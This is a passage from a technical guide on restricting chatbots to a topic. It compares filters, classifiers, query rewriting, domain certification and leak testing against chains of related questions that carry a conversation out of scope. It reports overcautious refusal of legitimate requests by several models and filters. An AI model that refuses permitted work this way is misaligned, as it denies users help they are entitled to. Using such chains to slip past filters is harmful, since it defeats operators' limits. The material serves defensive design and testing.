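An operator can keep the anchors fixed and use more of them. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, divide the example messages for each permitted request into two clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a radius

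$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where *μ* is the average distance from the cluster's examples to its centre, *σ* is the standard deviation of those distances, and *λ* is a number the operator chooses. The filter admits a message that falls within the radius of at least one cluster.

Suppose that questions about oven temperatures are on average 4 units from their cluster's centre, with a standard deviation of 1, while questions about what to cook for guests are on average 10 units from theirs, with a standard deviation of 2. With *λ* = 1, the radii are 4 + 1 = 5 and 10 + 2 = 12. A message 6 units from the first centre is too far, but one 11 units from the second is acceptable. A single threshold for both clusters would be too loose for the first or too strict for the second.

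Xu and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of user requests. They hid some types of request during training and treated them as out of scope in the test. This is demanding, especially on Banking77, where every request is about banking and the hidden types closely resemble the permitted ones. The table shows the results with a quarter of the types hidden. F1 combines the share of relevant messages that a method finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

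| Collection | Out-of-scope F1: clusters | Out-of-scope F1: best earlier method | Permitted requests F1: clusters | Permitted requests F1: best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
| StackOverflow | 75.6 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Banking77 | 86.5 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 86.4 |

The clusters detected out-of-scope requests better in all three collections, though only slightly in two, but the system handled permitted requests worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small language models that sort messages after the filter has admitted them. The radii probably contribute too. For CLINC150, Xu and colleagues used *λ* = 0.5. If distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's own training examples lie outside its radius at that setting, though some of these will fall within another cluster. With *λ* = 1, the figure is 16%. An operator who cares more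 about false refusals can raise *λ*, but the filter will then admit more near misses.

### A closed list of tasks

A bank might need its assistant only to check balances, block lost cards and do a few dozen other tasks. A classifier can match each message to one of these tasks or label it "none of these", in which case the assistant declines.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared two ways of matching messages to a list of 150 tasks. RoBERTa, a small language model, learned from thousands of labelled examples. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, received only the task names. RoBERTa caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope messages and Claude caught 85.6%. But Claude also refused more legitimate messages. The published scores imply false refusal rates of roughly 0.2% for RoBERTa and 3.5% for Claude.

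If 500 of 10,000 messages were out of scope, RoBERTa would let through about 210 of them and refuse about 20 legitimate messages, while Claude would let through 72 and refuse about 330. A shop with harmless products and impatient customers might reasonably prefer RoBERTa. RoBERTa was also far faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per message while Claude took about a second.

Claude does better than RoBERTa when the list changes. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, where it scored zero because it could not output labels it hadn't learned. Claude scored 93.9% when given the new list. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that fine-tuned classifiers in general need new data and retraining whenever the policy changes.

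A system can also combine the two approaches. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that decides the easy cases and sends a language model only the messages that look unlike the training data. The language model then chooses among the classifier's three best guesses and "out of scope". The paper tests this on real messages from a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When every message went to the language model, fine-tuning that model raised the share of out-of-scope messages it caught from 40% to 70%. But only 51% of the messages it marked as out of scope really were, so nearly half of its refusals would have gone to legitimate users. Real users' messages are evidently harder to classify than those in most test collections.

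What a chatbot does after wrongly accepting a message matters as much as how often it makes that mistake. If each task triggers a fixed procedure, a question about road beds that the classifier mistakes for a request to convert units will produce a unit conversion, so the user gains nothing by getting past the filter. If the classifier instead passes accepted messages to a general language model, the model may answer the question about road beds in full. A closed list of tasks with fixed procedures is therefore the safest design for a bank, but it would make a poor recipe assistant, since nobody can list in advance everything that people want to know about cooking.

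### Judging relevance to a written scope

For open-ended subjects, a trained classifier can compare each message with a description of the scope. The best filter in the study by Chua and colleagues was a cross-encoder, a model that reads the system prompt and the user's message together, so it can relate particular words in the message to particular words in the scope. A bi-encoder, which embeds the two texts separately and then compares the embeddings, did nearly as well after training on the same data.

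The researchers tested their filters on 17,201 pairs of a system prompt and a user message. The table below applies their results to 10,000 messages, of which 500 are off-topic. The last column assumes that half of the test pairs were off-topic, as the researchers intended when they generated the data.

| Filter | Off-topic messages caught | Off-topic messages let through, of 500 | Legitimate messages refused, of 9,500 |
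|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the system prompt | 42% | 290 | about 120 |
| Nearest of six examples | 63% | 185 | about 380 |
| GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse | 97% | 15 | about 590 |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge | 99% | 5 | about 500 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 95% | 25 | about 90 |
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 99% | 5 | about 100 |

Chua and colleagues rounded their figures to two decimals, so the true number of false refusals for each fine-tuned filter could be anywhere from about 50 to 140. Even so, the fine-tuned filters clearly did best. GPT-4o caught nearly as many off-topic messages, but more than half of its refusals would have gone to legitimate customers. This is partly because legitimate messages are so much more common in the example that a false refusal rate of 6% means about 570 refusals among 9,500 legitimate customers.

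A stricter threshold would let the cosine filter catch far more than 42% of off-topic messages, since it correctly ranks 89% of random pairs of one off-topic and one legitimate message. But it would also refuse many more legitimate messages, and no threshold would bring the filter close to the cross-encoder, which ranks 99% of such pairs correctly.

The 99% also warrants some caution because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test messages, and many of the off-topic ones were far from the scope, such as a request for a Python program. On messages written by another model, Llama 3.1, the cross-encoder caught 94% and the bi-encoder 90%. Any of these filters might do worse on a subject like the salt trade, which is halfway between bread and Roman roads.

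All of these scores are for single messages, and Chua and colleagues left conversations for future work. An operator who gives the classifier the whole conversation, to help with follow-up questions, has to test that setup for leaks. The scores are also weaker evidence of accuracy in that setup, because the classifier was not trained on whole conversations.

### A fixed anchor with a check on continuity

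A chatbot that compares messages only with a fixed anchor may refuse short follow-ups, so an operator might also compare them with the previous turn. The result depends on whether a message must pass both tests or only one.

If a message has to pass both the fixed-anchor check and the continuity check, no chain can leave the scope, because the filter admits only messages that the anchor check would admit on its own. The continuity check therefore adds no protection against chains. It only turns away customers who change the subject within the scope, such as someone who has finished with bread and now wants a fish curry. Requiring similarity to several recent subjects, as in the clique chains described earlier, would turn away even more of them.

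If a message has to pass only one of the tests, the filter leaks as badly as a rolling rule, because it still accepts every step the rolling rule would accept. On the invented map with a threshold of 0.90, a user could again get from recipes to civil engineering in four steps.

A better combination gives the fixed anchor two thresholds. For example, a filter might accept any message whose similarity to recipes is at least 0.90, and accept one that scores between 0.75 and 0.90 only if its similarity to the last admitted message is at least 0.90. The salt trade scores 0.77 with recipes and 0.94 with salt, so the filter refuses it as an opening question but accepts it after a question about salt. Roman roads score 0.50 with recipes, which is below the lower threshold, so the filter refuses them whatever came before.

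With this rule, a conversation can widen the scope only as far as the lower threshold. Accepting the salt trade after salt is still a leak if the operator considers it out of scope, so the lower threshold has to be high enough that the operator would tolerate everything above it. Some follow-ups will still fail. For example, "And how long?" may score below 0.75 with recipes because it doesn't mention its subject, and lowering the threshold would be a poor way to let it through.

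### Answers limited to approved documents

An assistant can also search a collection of approved documents for passages that resemble the question and answer from those, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A conversation cannot add new documents to the collection, such as a manual on road construction. However, the search will usually return something, because some passage is always the closest match even if it is irrelevant, and the model may fill any gaps from its training. The prompt in *Learn to Refuse* (2023), an early design of this kind, includes the instruction to answer only from the supplied knowledge three times in a row, which suggests that the instruction was hard to enforce.

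More recent models still often fail to admit that they lack an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 language models on 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that a wiki documented only after March 2025. The models correctly admitted that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without the wiki and 56.4% of the time with passages from one search of its March 2025 version. When they could ask for further searches, the figure fell to 46.4%, perhaps because more passages on related subjects made an answer look better supported. Some of the remaining responses wrongly insisted that the feature didn't exist instead of giving an answer.

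Each question in this test followed a short scenario about familiar parts of the game. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested answered "I don't know" more often. This is some reason to worry about chains, because a conversation about bread and salt also puts familiar material before an unfamiliar question. The comparison is loose, though, because the scenario was in the same message as the question and also affected which passages the search found.

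Training a model to abstain helps, but it also makes the model refuse many questions it could answer. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained this way, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *RefusalBench* (2025) found a similar trade-off in models from that year. The best one reached a refusal accuracy of 73.0% with a single document, and no model exceeded 47.4% with several documents. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

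A separate filter can check each question before the search begins. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested a small statistical classifier and GPT-4o as filters on 150 questions about COVID-19 vaccines and 150 messages from users of the forum 4chan who had attacked a real vaccine chatbot. The classifier caught 48 of the 4chan messages and refused 16 of the vaccine questions. GPT-4o caught 89 and refused 24. Similar classifiers had scored about 94% on ordinary out-of-scope questions. This large drop may overstate the problem, because the researchers noticed that the chatbot's documents could answer some of the 4chan messages.

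An operator who needs more certainty can have the chatbot only quote approved passages word for word. The worst a chain can then produce is an irrelevant passage. But customers can no longer get an answer that combines several documents or fits their own situation, which is often the reason for using a language model.

### Models trained to stay in their domain

Instead of adding a filter, an operator can train the model itself to refuse other subjects. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to do this. In one experiment, Mistral 7B, a small open model, was supposed to handle six kinds of language task, such as summarizing news and judging whether a review was positive. The researchers trained it to refuse mathematics and programming, and also tested it on kinds of request absent from the training data.

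| Method | Refusals of mathematics and programming | Refusals of kinds of request absent from training | Refusals of permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers and refusals | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Probe | 100% | 91% | 19% |

Circuit breakers are a training method that changes the model's internal representation of forbidden requests so that the model can't answer them normally. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and outputs whether to refuse.

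Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best results on subjects the model had seen and the worst on those it hadn't. The weak results on unseen subjects matter because a chain usually ends on a subject that nobody thought to list. In other experiments, Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning did much better when the examples of forbidden requests were more varied. An operator who chooses this method should therefore include a wide range of refusals in the training data and hold out some subjects for testing. The figures come from single requests to a small model that is now old. A model that reads the whole conversation might become more permissive as the subject drifts, and these experiments can't rule that out.

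Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer something stronger, a limit on off-topic answers that holds for every possible conversation. Their system, VALID, uses two models. A large general model proposes an answer. A small guide model, trained only on texts from the permitted domain, then calculates how probable that answer would be as a piece of in-domain text. If *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the proposed answer and *N* is its length in tokens, the system accepts the answer only if

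$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where *L* is the probability according to the large model, *G* is the probability according to the guide, and *k* is a number the operator sets. If the answer fails, the large model tries again, up to *T* times in total, after which the system declines.

Suppose *k* = 2, so that an answer passes only if the large model gives it at most 4 times the probability per token that the guide does. The large model gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.1. If the answer is about bread, a guide trained on recipes might give each token 0.05. The ratio is 2, and the answer passes. If the answer is about road beds, the guide might give each token 0.01. The ratio is 10, and the system rejects the answer.

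The guarantee takes two steps to prove. The system can produce *y* only if *y* passes the test, which means that *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2 to the power *kN*, times *G*(*y*). With up to *T* attempts, the probability of producing *y* is at most *T* times as large:

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$$

The conversation *x* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no chain of subjects can raise the limit. With one attempt, the probability of producing a particular 20-token answer about road beds is at most (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

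That tiny limit applies to only one exact wording. A short answer about road beds can be written in an enormous number of ways, and the limits for all of them could add up to a substantial probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate this sum in practice, and instead report the highest limit for any single answer in a sample of off-topic texts.

The guarantee also reduces accuracy. On a test of medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every sampled off-topic answer, the score fell to 66.7%, and with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%, because the system rejected more correct answers. The guide also evaluates the answer without the user's question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax assistant could therefore reply "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower.

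VALID requires the probabilities that the large model assigns to its own words and enough in-domain text to train a guide, so it suits operators who run their own models. Most operators would benefit more from a good classifier on incoming messages. But for those who must show that no conversation can loosen the restriction, VALID is the strongest of these designs that still lets a language model write freely.

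### Keeping a growing store of examples in place

Some operators will want the filter to learn new phrasings from customers. As explained earlier, a store that adds every admitted message drifts. If the filter uses the store's average, the drift is faster when the store also discards old examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) gives the formula for a store of fixed size *n* that replaces an old example *xᵢ* with a new one *x*. Its average *c* moves to

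$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - x_i)$$

With 100 examples close to the centre, each new message at the edge of the permitted region moves the centre by about a hundredth of the region's radius. A hundred such messages move it by at least a full radius. The next hundred can move it just as far, whereas in a store that only grows they would move it less.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied this kind of attack on systems that learn what normal data look like in order to detect intrusions or spam. They proved that an unrestricted attacker can move the centre effectively, but that suitable outside constraints strictly limit how far it can move. One constraint they examined was a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic. A topic filter can use a simpler constraint because the operator still has the original anchor.

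The remedy is to compare each message with the original anchor before storing it, however well it matches the stored examples. Suppose the recipe assistant's filter admits a message that scores at least 0.90 with any stored example, but stores it only if it also scores at least 0.90 with recipes. A question about salt scores 0.94 with recipes, so the filter admits and stores it. A question about the salt trade then scores 0.94 with salt but only 0.77 with recipes, so the filter admits it without storing it. A question about Roman roads scores only 0.77 with salt, the nearest stored example, so the filter refuses it.

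The store can therefore extend the scope by one step at most. Every stored example lies within 25.8 degrees of the anchor, and every admitted message lies within 25.8 degrees of a stored example, so no message more than 51.7 degrees from the anchor can get in. If that is too far, the operator can make the test for additions stricter. Requiring a score of at least 0.98 with the anchor reduces the limit to 37.3 degrees, which excludes the salt trade at 40 degrees but still lets the store collect new ways of asking about recipes.

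The limit works only if nobody changes the anchor by accident. The original examples should be in a separate file that the program can read but not alter, and a person should review proposed additions, especially those near the limit, before they take effect. When the business changes, for instance because the recipe site starts to review restaurants, the operator should rewrite the anchor and check the old additions against it. The operator should repeat this check after switching to a new embedding model, because the switch moves all the examples and can change which of them lie within the limit.

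### Subjects that need a barrier of their own

No topic restriction should be the only barrier against encouragement of suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation, help with terrorism, or instructions for making weapons or poisons. For these subjects, even a low rate of false acceptance is too high. Chua and colleagues paired prompts from three collections of harmful requests with unrelated system prompts, so a perfect topic filter would have refused them all. The cross-encoder that caught 99% of ordinary off-topic messages missed between 17% and 26% of these harmful prompts, and the bi-encoder missed between 1% and 14%.

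A harmful request can also be on topic. Emde and colleagues mention a meal-planning tool that produced toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. A perfect topic filter would have let those requests through because they were for recipes. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether the documents support an answer from whether the chatbot should give it, and leave the second question to a different filter.

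Such filters exist as separate products. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a model that checks each message before it reaches the chatbot and returns safety scores for several categories of harm. The operator's software then decides whether to block the message, ask for clarification or pass it to a person. The system in *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) calls a language model separately for each of eleven kinds of harm, including self-harm, terrorism, exploitation and dangerous instructions. Eleven calls per message are expensive, and a small shop could probably manage with one model that covers all the categories. That model should also check the chatbot's answers, since a user can spread a dangerous request over several messages that each look harmless.

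A separate filter also allows a better reply. If someone tells a recipe assistant that they want to die, replying "I can only help with cooking" follows the topic restriction but is a terrible response. A filter that detects self-harm can give the number of a crisis line or bring in a member of staff.

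## Judging follow-up questions without moving the boundary

A fixed anchor keeps a conversation from widening a chatbot's scope, but it works badly for follow-up questions. Someone who has just received a bread recipe may ask, "And how long does that take?" The same words could be about applying for a passport or building a bridge, so a filter that compares only those words with recipes will probably refuse to answer an ordinary customer.

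Messages that depend on earlier turns are common. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) cites a study of 2,000 Chinese conversations in which more than 70% of utterances referred back to something or left something out. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of 180 conversations, once with the earlier turns and once without. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do. The model wrote each answer only once, so some of these differences may be random. But the answers based on the whole conversation satisfied the request better on average.

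Operators therefore give the filter some of the conversation. If the filter compares each message with the previous turn, it becomes a rolling rule and lets chains through. An operator might instead join all the user's messages and compare the whole text with the fixed anchor. This can be worse, because the user can then get through without a chain. Suppose the embedding of a joined text is the average of the embeddings of its parts. On the invented map, five questions about recipes followed by one about civil engineering then score 0.98 with recipes, although the last question alone scores 0.17.

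Search engines have a similar problem. In *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), searching with the whole conversation gave worse results than searching with the last message alone, and often returned the same passages over and over.

### Rewriting the question first

To keep the boundary from moving, the chatbot should use the conversation history only to work out what the user is asking, then check that question against the original scope.

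1. Give a language model the conversation and the latest message, and have it rewrite the message as a stand-alone question. It should replace words such as "it" and "that" with what they refer to, restore anything the user left out, and change nothing else.
2. Give the filter the rewritten question without the conversation, and compare it with the operator's original anchor.
3. If the question passes, send the rewritten version to the chatbot, along with the conversation. If not, decline.

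Suppose the user has asked for a bread recipe and then asks, "And how long does that take?" The rewritten question is "How long does it take to make bread?" It might score 0.97 for similarity to recipes, so a filter with a threshold of 0.90 would admit it.

The user then asks why dough needs salt, and the chatbot's answer mentions that the Romans carried salt along a road called the Via Salaria. The user asks, "And how long did that take to build?" Rewriting turns this into "How long did the Via Salaria take to build?", which scores about 0.50, so the filter declines it. A rolling rule that counted the chatbot's answer as the previous turn would probably have admitted both questions, while a fixed anchor without rewriting would probably have refused both.

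The chatbot still needs the full conversation in step 3 because a short summary loses too much. When Tannenbaum replaced the earlier turns with a summary of at most 160 words, 30.8% of the answers differed materially from those based on the full conversation. But the rewritten question should replace the user's latest message. Otherwise the chatbot might interpret the user's words differently from the rewriting model and answer a question that the filter never checked.

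Refused questions should stay in the history. Keeping them does no harm here because the anchor never moves, though it would be dangerous under a rolling rule. Removing them can cause the rewriting model to misread a follow-up. For example, if the assistant declines a question about road beds and the user replies, "Just the short version, then," a model that can't see the refused question may produce a request for a shorter bread recipe.

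Because the anchor is fixed, a chain of questions can get a forbidden subject through only by causing the rewriting model to rewrite a question incorrectly. The restriction's security now depends on that model.

Another design does both jobs in one step. The prompt in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) supplies the earlier utterances as context but asks the model to match only the last one to an intent from a fixed list, or to label it unknown. This saves a model call, but the operator has no rewritten question to inspect when a verdict looks wrong.

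### How accurate the rewrites are

The strictest measure is how often a rewrite matches a reference version word for word. In *Two-stage Incomplete Utterance Rewriting on Editing Operation* (2025), a model trained for the task matched the reference in 73.5% of cases, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 did so in 35.7%. These figures understate accuracy because a correct rewrite in different words counts as a failure. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023.

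Other researchers measure whether rewriting helps a search engine find the right passages. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2025 comparison on harder conversations, including some about banking and telecommunications. The table shows what share of the relevant passages appeared among the first five results.

| Search method | 2025: last message | 2025: rewritten | 2026: last message | 2026: rewritten |
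|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 20% | 25% | 29% | 36% |
| Embeddings (BGE) | 30% | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Learned word weights (Elser) | 49% | 52% | 40% | 49% |

Rewriting helped every method. The embedding results are the most relevant to a similarity filter, and their 2026 gain was the largest in the table. With Elser, rewriting raised the share from 39% to 52% for questions that depended on earlier turns. It also raised the share from 40% to 46% for questions that were already complete, so part of the benefit seems to come from extra detail, which is useful in a search but risky in a topic filter.

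Automatic rewrites are still worse than human ones. *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* (Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović, 2026) scored search results from 0 to 1 by how well they ranked the relevant passages. Results from human rewrites scored 0.345, and those from the best automatic method scored 0.231.

These figures don't measure how often topic verdicts are wrong, because a search can succeed with a slightly wrong query or fail with a perfect one. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese study, where adding a rewriting model to two live chatbots improved the detection of what users wanted.

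### Three ways to go wrong

The first danger is that the model rewrites the follow-up question incorrectly. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I mean black garlic," which a model might expand into a question about using black garlic in gourmet cooking. In a search, this mistake brings up some irrelevant pages, but in a recipe assistant's filter it could reverse the decision, because cooking is a plausible detail to add to a question in a conversation about cooking. "How did they transport it?" might become "How did the Romans transport salt for cooking?" and pass the filter.

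Checking the rewrite against the history catches only some of these additions. *WeFair* (2026) discusses a search for "crepe cake" by someone who had watched lunch recipes some time ago and, more recently, videos of people eating. Nothing in the history supports a rewrite that specifies a dairy-free cake. Adding "how to make" has a basis in the history, but it still changes what the person asked for.

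Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore instruct their model only to resolve references and to leave a message alone if it already makes sense. It also seems prudent to leave the chatbot's scope out of the rewriting prompt, since repeated mentions of recipes may well lead the model to add recipes to its rewrites. If a language model does the filtering, giving it the user's original message alongside the rewritten question should make invented additions easier to notice. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that searching with both texts also worked better than searching with either alone.

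Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that rewriting can also leave out important context. Suppose a user mentions an icy driveway, asks about types of salt, and then asks, "How much do I need?" If the rewrite is "How much salt do I need?", the filter will probably treat it as a cooking question.

Rewriting a follow-up question can also go wrong when the user has changed the subject. After several questions about pizza, someone writes, "I'm building the garden oven now. How thick should the base be?" A model still following the earlier subject may rewrite this as "How thick should a pizza base be?" The filter admits the rewritten question, and the user gets either a useless answer or, if the chatbot works out what the user meant, advice on masonry. *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations with Novel Dynamic Routing* (2025)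 describes a similar mistake in a customer service system, which kept treating a customer's questions as billing questions after the customer had moved on to technical support.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models cope with such changes, using 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and tool use.

| How the user presented the task | Correct results |
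|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| The same, with two clarifying questions added | 51.0% |
| The same, with a change that the user proposed and then accepted | 49.9% |
| The same, with a change that the user proposed and then rejected | 47.4% |

Two harmless clarifying questions account for more than half of the further drop in the last two rows. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the length of the conversation, regardless of its content. But after a change was rejected or accepted, the new errors often included content that no longer applied. A rewriting model may likewise bring back a subject the user has dropped, so its instructions should specify that later statements override earlier ones.

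Finally, a question can belong to two subjects. "Can I put table salt on an icy driveway?" is partly about a kitchen ingredient and partly about road maintenance, and even a perfect rewrite doesn't change that. The operator has to decide whether such questions are in scope and can add a few of them to the filter's examples.

A message can also fit two subjects. If the conversation has covered both pizza and the garden oven, "How thick should the base be?" could be about either, and the assistant should ask which one the user means. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models did poorly on questions with missing information because they tended to pick a plausible interpretation and answer that. The rewriting prompt should therefore let the model return "unclear" instead of a guess.

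### Keeping a limit over many turns

To rewrite a question correctly, a model has to remember conditions that the user stated earlier and has not repeated. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) studied this with dates in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*. They generated about 1.5 million series of questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one series, a user might ask who the British prime minister was in 2012 and then who the deputy was at that time. A model that forgets the date is likely to name the current deputy.

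Atri and colleagues report that accuracy held up when a question restated the date and fell sharply when the model had to infer it. Their main results instead compare different kinds of history. The GPT-4 version they tested answered the last question correctly 51.6% of the time when the history contained the correct earlier answers, but 35.3% when it contained the model's own answers. With the model's own answers in the history, accuracy fell from 35.2% in series of two questions to 12.1% in series of five.

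Dates are not subjects, and the models in this study are old, but the gap between the two kinds of history is still relevant to rewriting because a chatbot's mistakes become part of the text the rewriting model works from. Lupart and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear decline in search results as conversations grew longer when they used rewriting. But their benchmark was designed around conversations in which people had corrected the chatbot's answers, so it probably underestimates the problem.

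Relying on recent history can also make a system refuse too much. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, each with 20 requests that were harmless in that setting. In one, the assistant presents academic arguments for an ethics course. The best of four models, DeepSeek-R1, complied fully with 70% of the requests in the first five turns but only 56% over all twenty, which implies about 51% from the sixth turn onwards.

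The models saw the scenario only in the first turn. After that, they received the new request and at most their last four replies. Many of the requests looked unsafe without the scenario, so a model that could no longer see it had some reason to refuse. The experiment tested safety rather than topic limits, but a topic filter that sees only recent turns could make a similar mistake. A question about lye, a caustic chemical, seems out of place in a recipe assistant unless the filter can see that the user is making pretzels. A rewriting model that reads the whole conversation can add the pretzels back to the question even if the user mentioned them ten turns ago, but one that reads only the last four turns can't.

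### Restating the scope

An operator can also repeat the scope during the conversation, for example by inserting a reminder every five turns that the assistant discusses only cooking. This makes most sense when a language model judges the whole conversation, because a scope described only at the start may lose influence as the conversation grows.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested a related measure. They simulated 1.5 million conversations in which users revealed a question piece by piece, and compared the answers with those given when the question was asked all at once. Answer quality was 11.7% lower on average when the question came in pieces. Repeating the earlier pieces could fully restore quality with some search methods, chiefly those that first used a language model to extract names or keywords. With the other methods, it restored quality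 partly.

This supports the idea that repetition helps, but the repeated text was the user's own question. Handa and Azad did not test reminders of an operator's scope, and neither did Atri and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues. A reminder strengthens an instruction, but the model may still not follow it.

A reminder every few turns may also come too late. At a threshold of 0.90, a chain can reach a right angle from the starting subject in four steps, so this can happen between two reminders five turns apart. A description of the scope is usually a few sentences long, so the operator can include it every time the model judges a message. The rewriting design does this automatically, because the filter compares each rewritten question with the full scope.

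### Capping the distance from the anchor

A distance cap lets the conversation move in small steps but rejects any message too far from a fixed point. For example, the two-threshold filter in the previous section rejects any message whose similarity score with recipes is below 0.75.

The filter should compare follow-up questions with the operator's anchor rather than with the user's first message. Suppose the anchor is recipes, and the first message must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to it, while later messages need a similarity of at least 0.75 to the first message. The first message can then be up to 25.8 degrees from recipes and later ones up to 41.4 degrees further, for a total of 67.2 degrees, where the similarity to recipes is only 0.39. A user who opens with salt could reach Roman roads. If later messages instead needed a similarity of at least 0.75 to recipes, the filter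 would refuse questions about Roman roads.

A cap on the total distance travelled would be a mistake. A customer who moves from bread to salt, back to bread and then to salt again has turned 60 degrees in total but is only 20 degrees from recipes.

Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, use a similar measure to evaluate a chatbot's replies after a conversation. One score, local relevance, depends on how closely the reply matches the user's latest question. Another, historical consistency, depends on how well the reply fits the rest of the conversation. It is the higher of two numbers:

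$$\text{consistency} = \max\bigl(\text{link score},\ 0.85 \times \cos(\text{reply}, \text{first turn})\bigr)$$

The link score is 1 if every new item in the reply has a stated connection to something already mentioned. An item that is merely similar to an earlier one counts for 0.65, and an unconnected item for 0.20.

Taking the higher score lets chains of related subjects pass. In a conversation that opened with recipes, a reply about Roman roads scores 0.85 × 0.50, or about 0.43, for similarity to the first turn. But if the reply explains that the roads carried salt, and salt has already come up, the link score can be 1, which makes consistency 1. A reply with low consistency can also pass overall. With the standard weights, a reply that answers the question perfectly and contradicts nothing scores 0.84 even if consistency is at its minimum of 0.20, well above the pass mark of 0.60.

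This is reasonable for Shil and Samui's purpose, since a good general assistant should follow a user who changes the subject. Their scores also matched human ratings better than the other automatic evaluators they tested. A topic filter would have to measure similarity to the operator's anchor instead of the first turn, and require a minimum score on that measure alone. Shil and Samui did not test their method as a way to refuse messages.

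A cap is mathematically guaranteed to stop any chain at the chosen distance. Operators need to measure how many legitimate questions it refuses, especially if the filter does not rewrite follow-ups first.

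## Testing a finished chatbot for leaks

An operator can rule out some leaks by reading a filter's configuration, but only a test shows how often the finished chatbot answers questions it should decline. Most published tests measure how a chatbot handles a single off-topic question, so an operator needs a different test to measure how many more leaks a chain of related subjects causes.

### Tests with sudden changes of subject

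For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had language models write 1,080 conversations between a user and a chatbot with a fixed task, such as booking a flight or closing a bank account. The conversations cover nine fields and average about ten messages from each side. A language model then wrote diversions, user messages that the chatbot should decline under its instructions. In a flight-booking conversation, for example, the user suddenly asks how to get a pilot's licence.

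The researchers found these diversions too simple, so they asked two experts to write five more for each of 20 banking conversations. The table shows the share of each kind that the models declined. The last two rows show results for versions of NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on conversations that either GPT-4 or Mixtral wrote.

| Model | Machine-written diversions declined | Human-written diversions declined |
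|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% |
| Mixtral | 47.3% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4's conversations | 99.2% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on Mixtral's conversations | 99.8% | 94.9% |

Every model did worse on the human-written diversions. The last one did best on them, but it declined 3.3% of the legitimate messages in that test, compared with 0.5% for the other fine-tuned version. All these models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. The gap between the columns is still a good reason to have people write some of the test questions.

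Part of the gap comes from rules about things other than subject. The chatbots' instructions also covered tone and the order of steps, and 22.5% of the human-written diversions broke a rule about tone, compared with 4% of the machine-written ones. But the human-written diversions also tended to have higher cosine similarity to the chatbot's previous message. Sreedhar and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that has just confirmed a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is an obvious change of subject, while a question about beaches near Miami seems like a natural follow-up, the kind of step that makes up a chain of related subjects.

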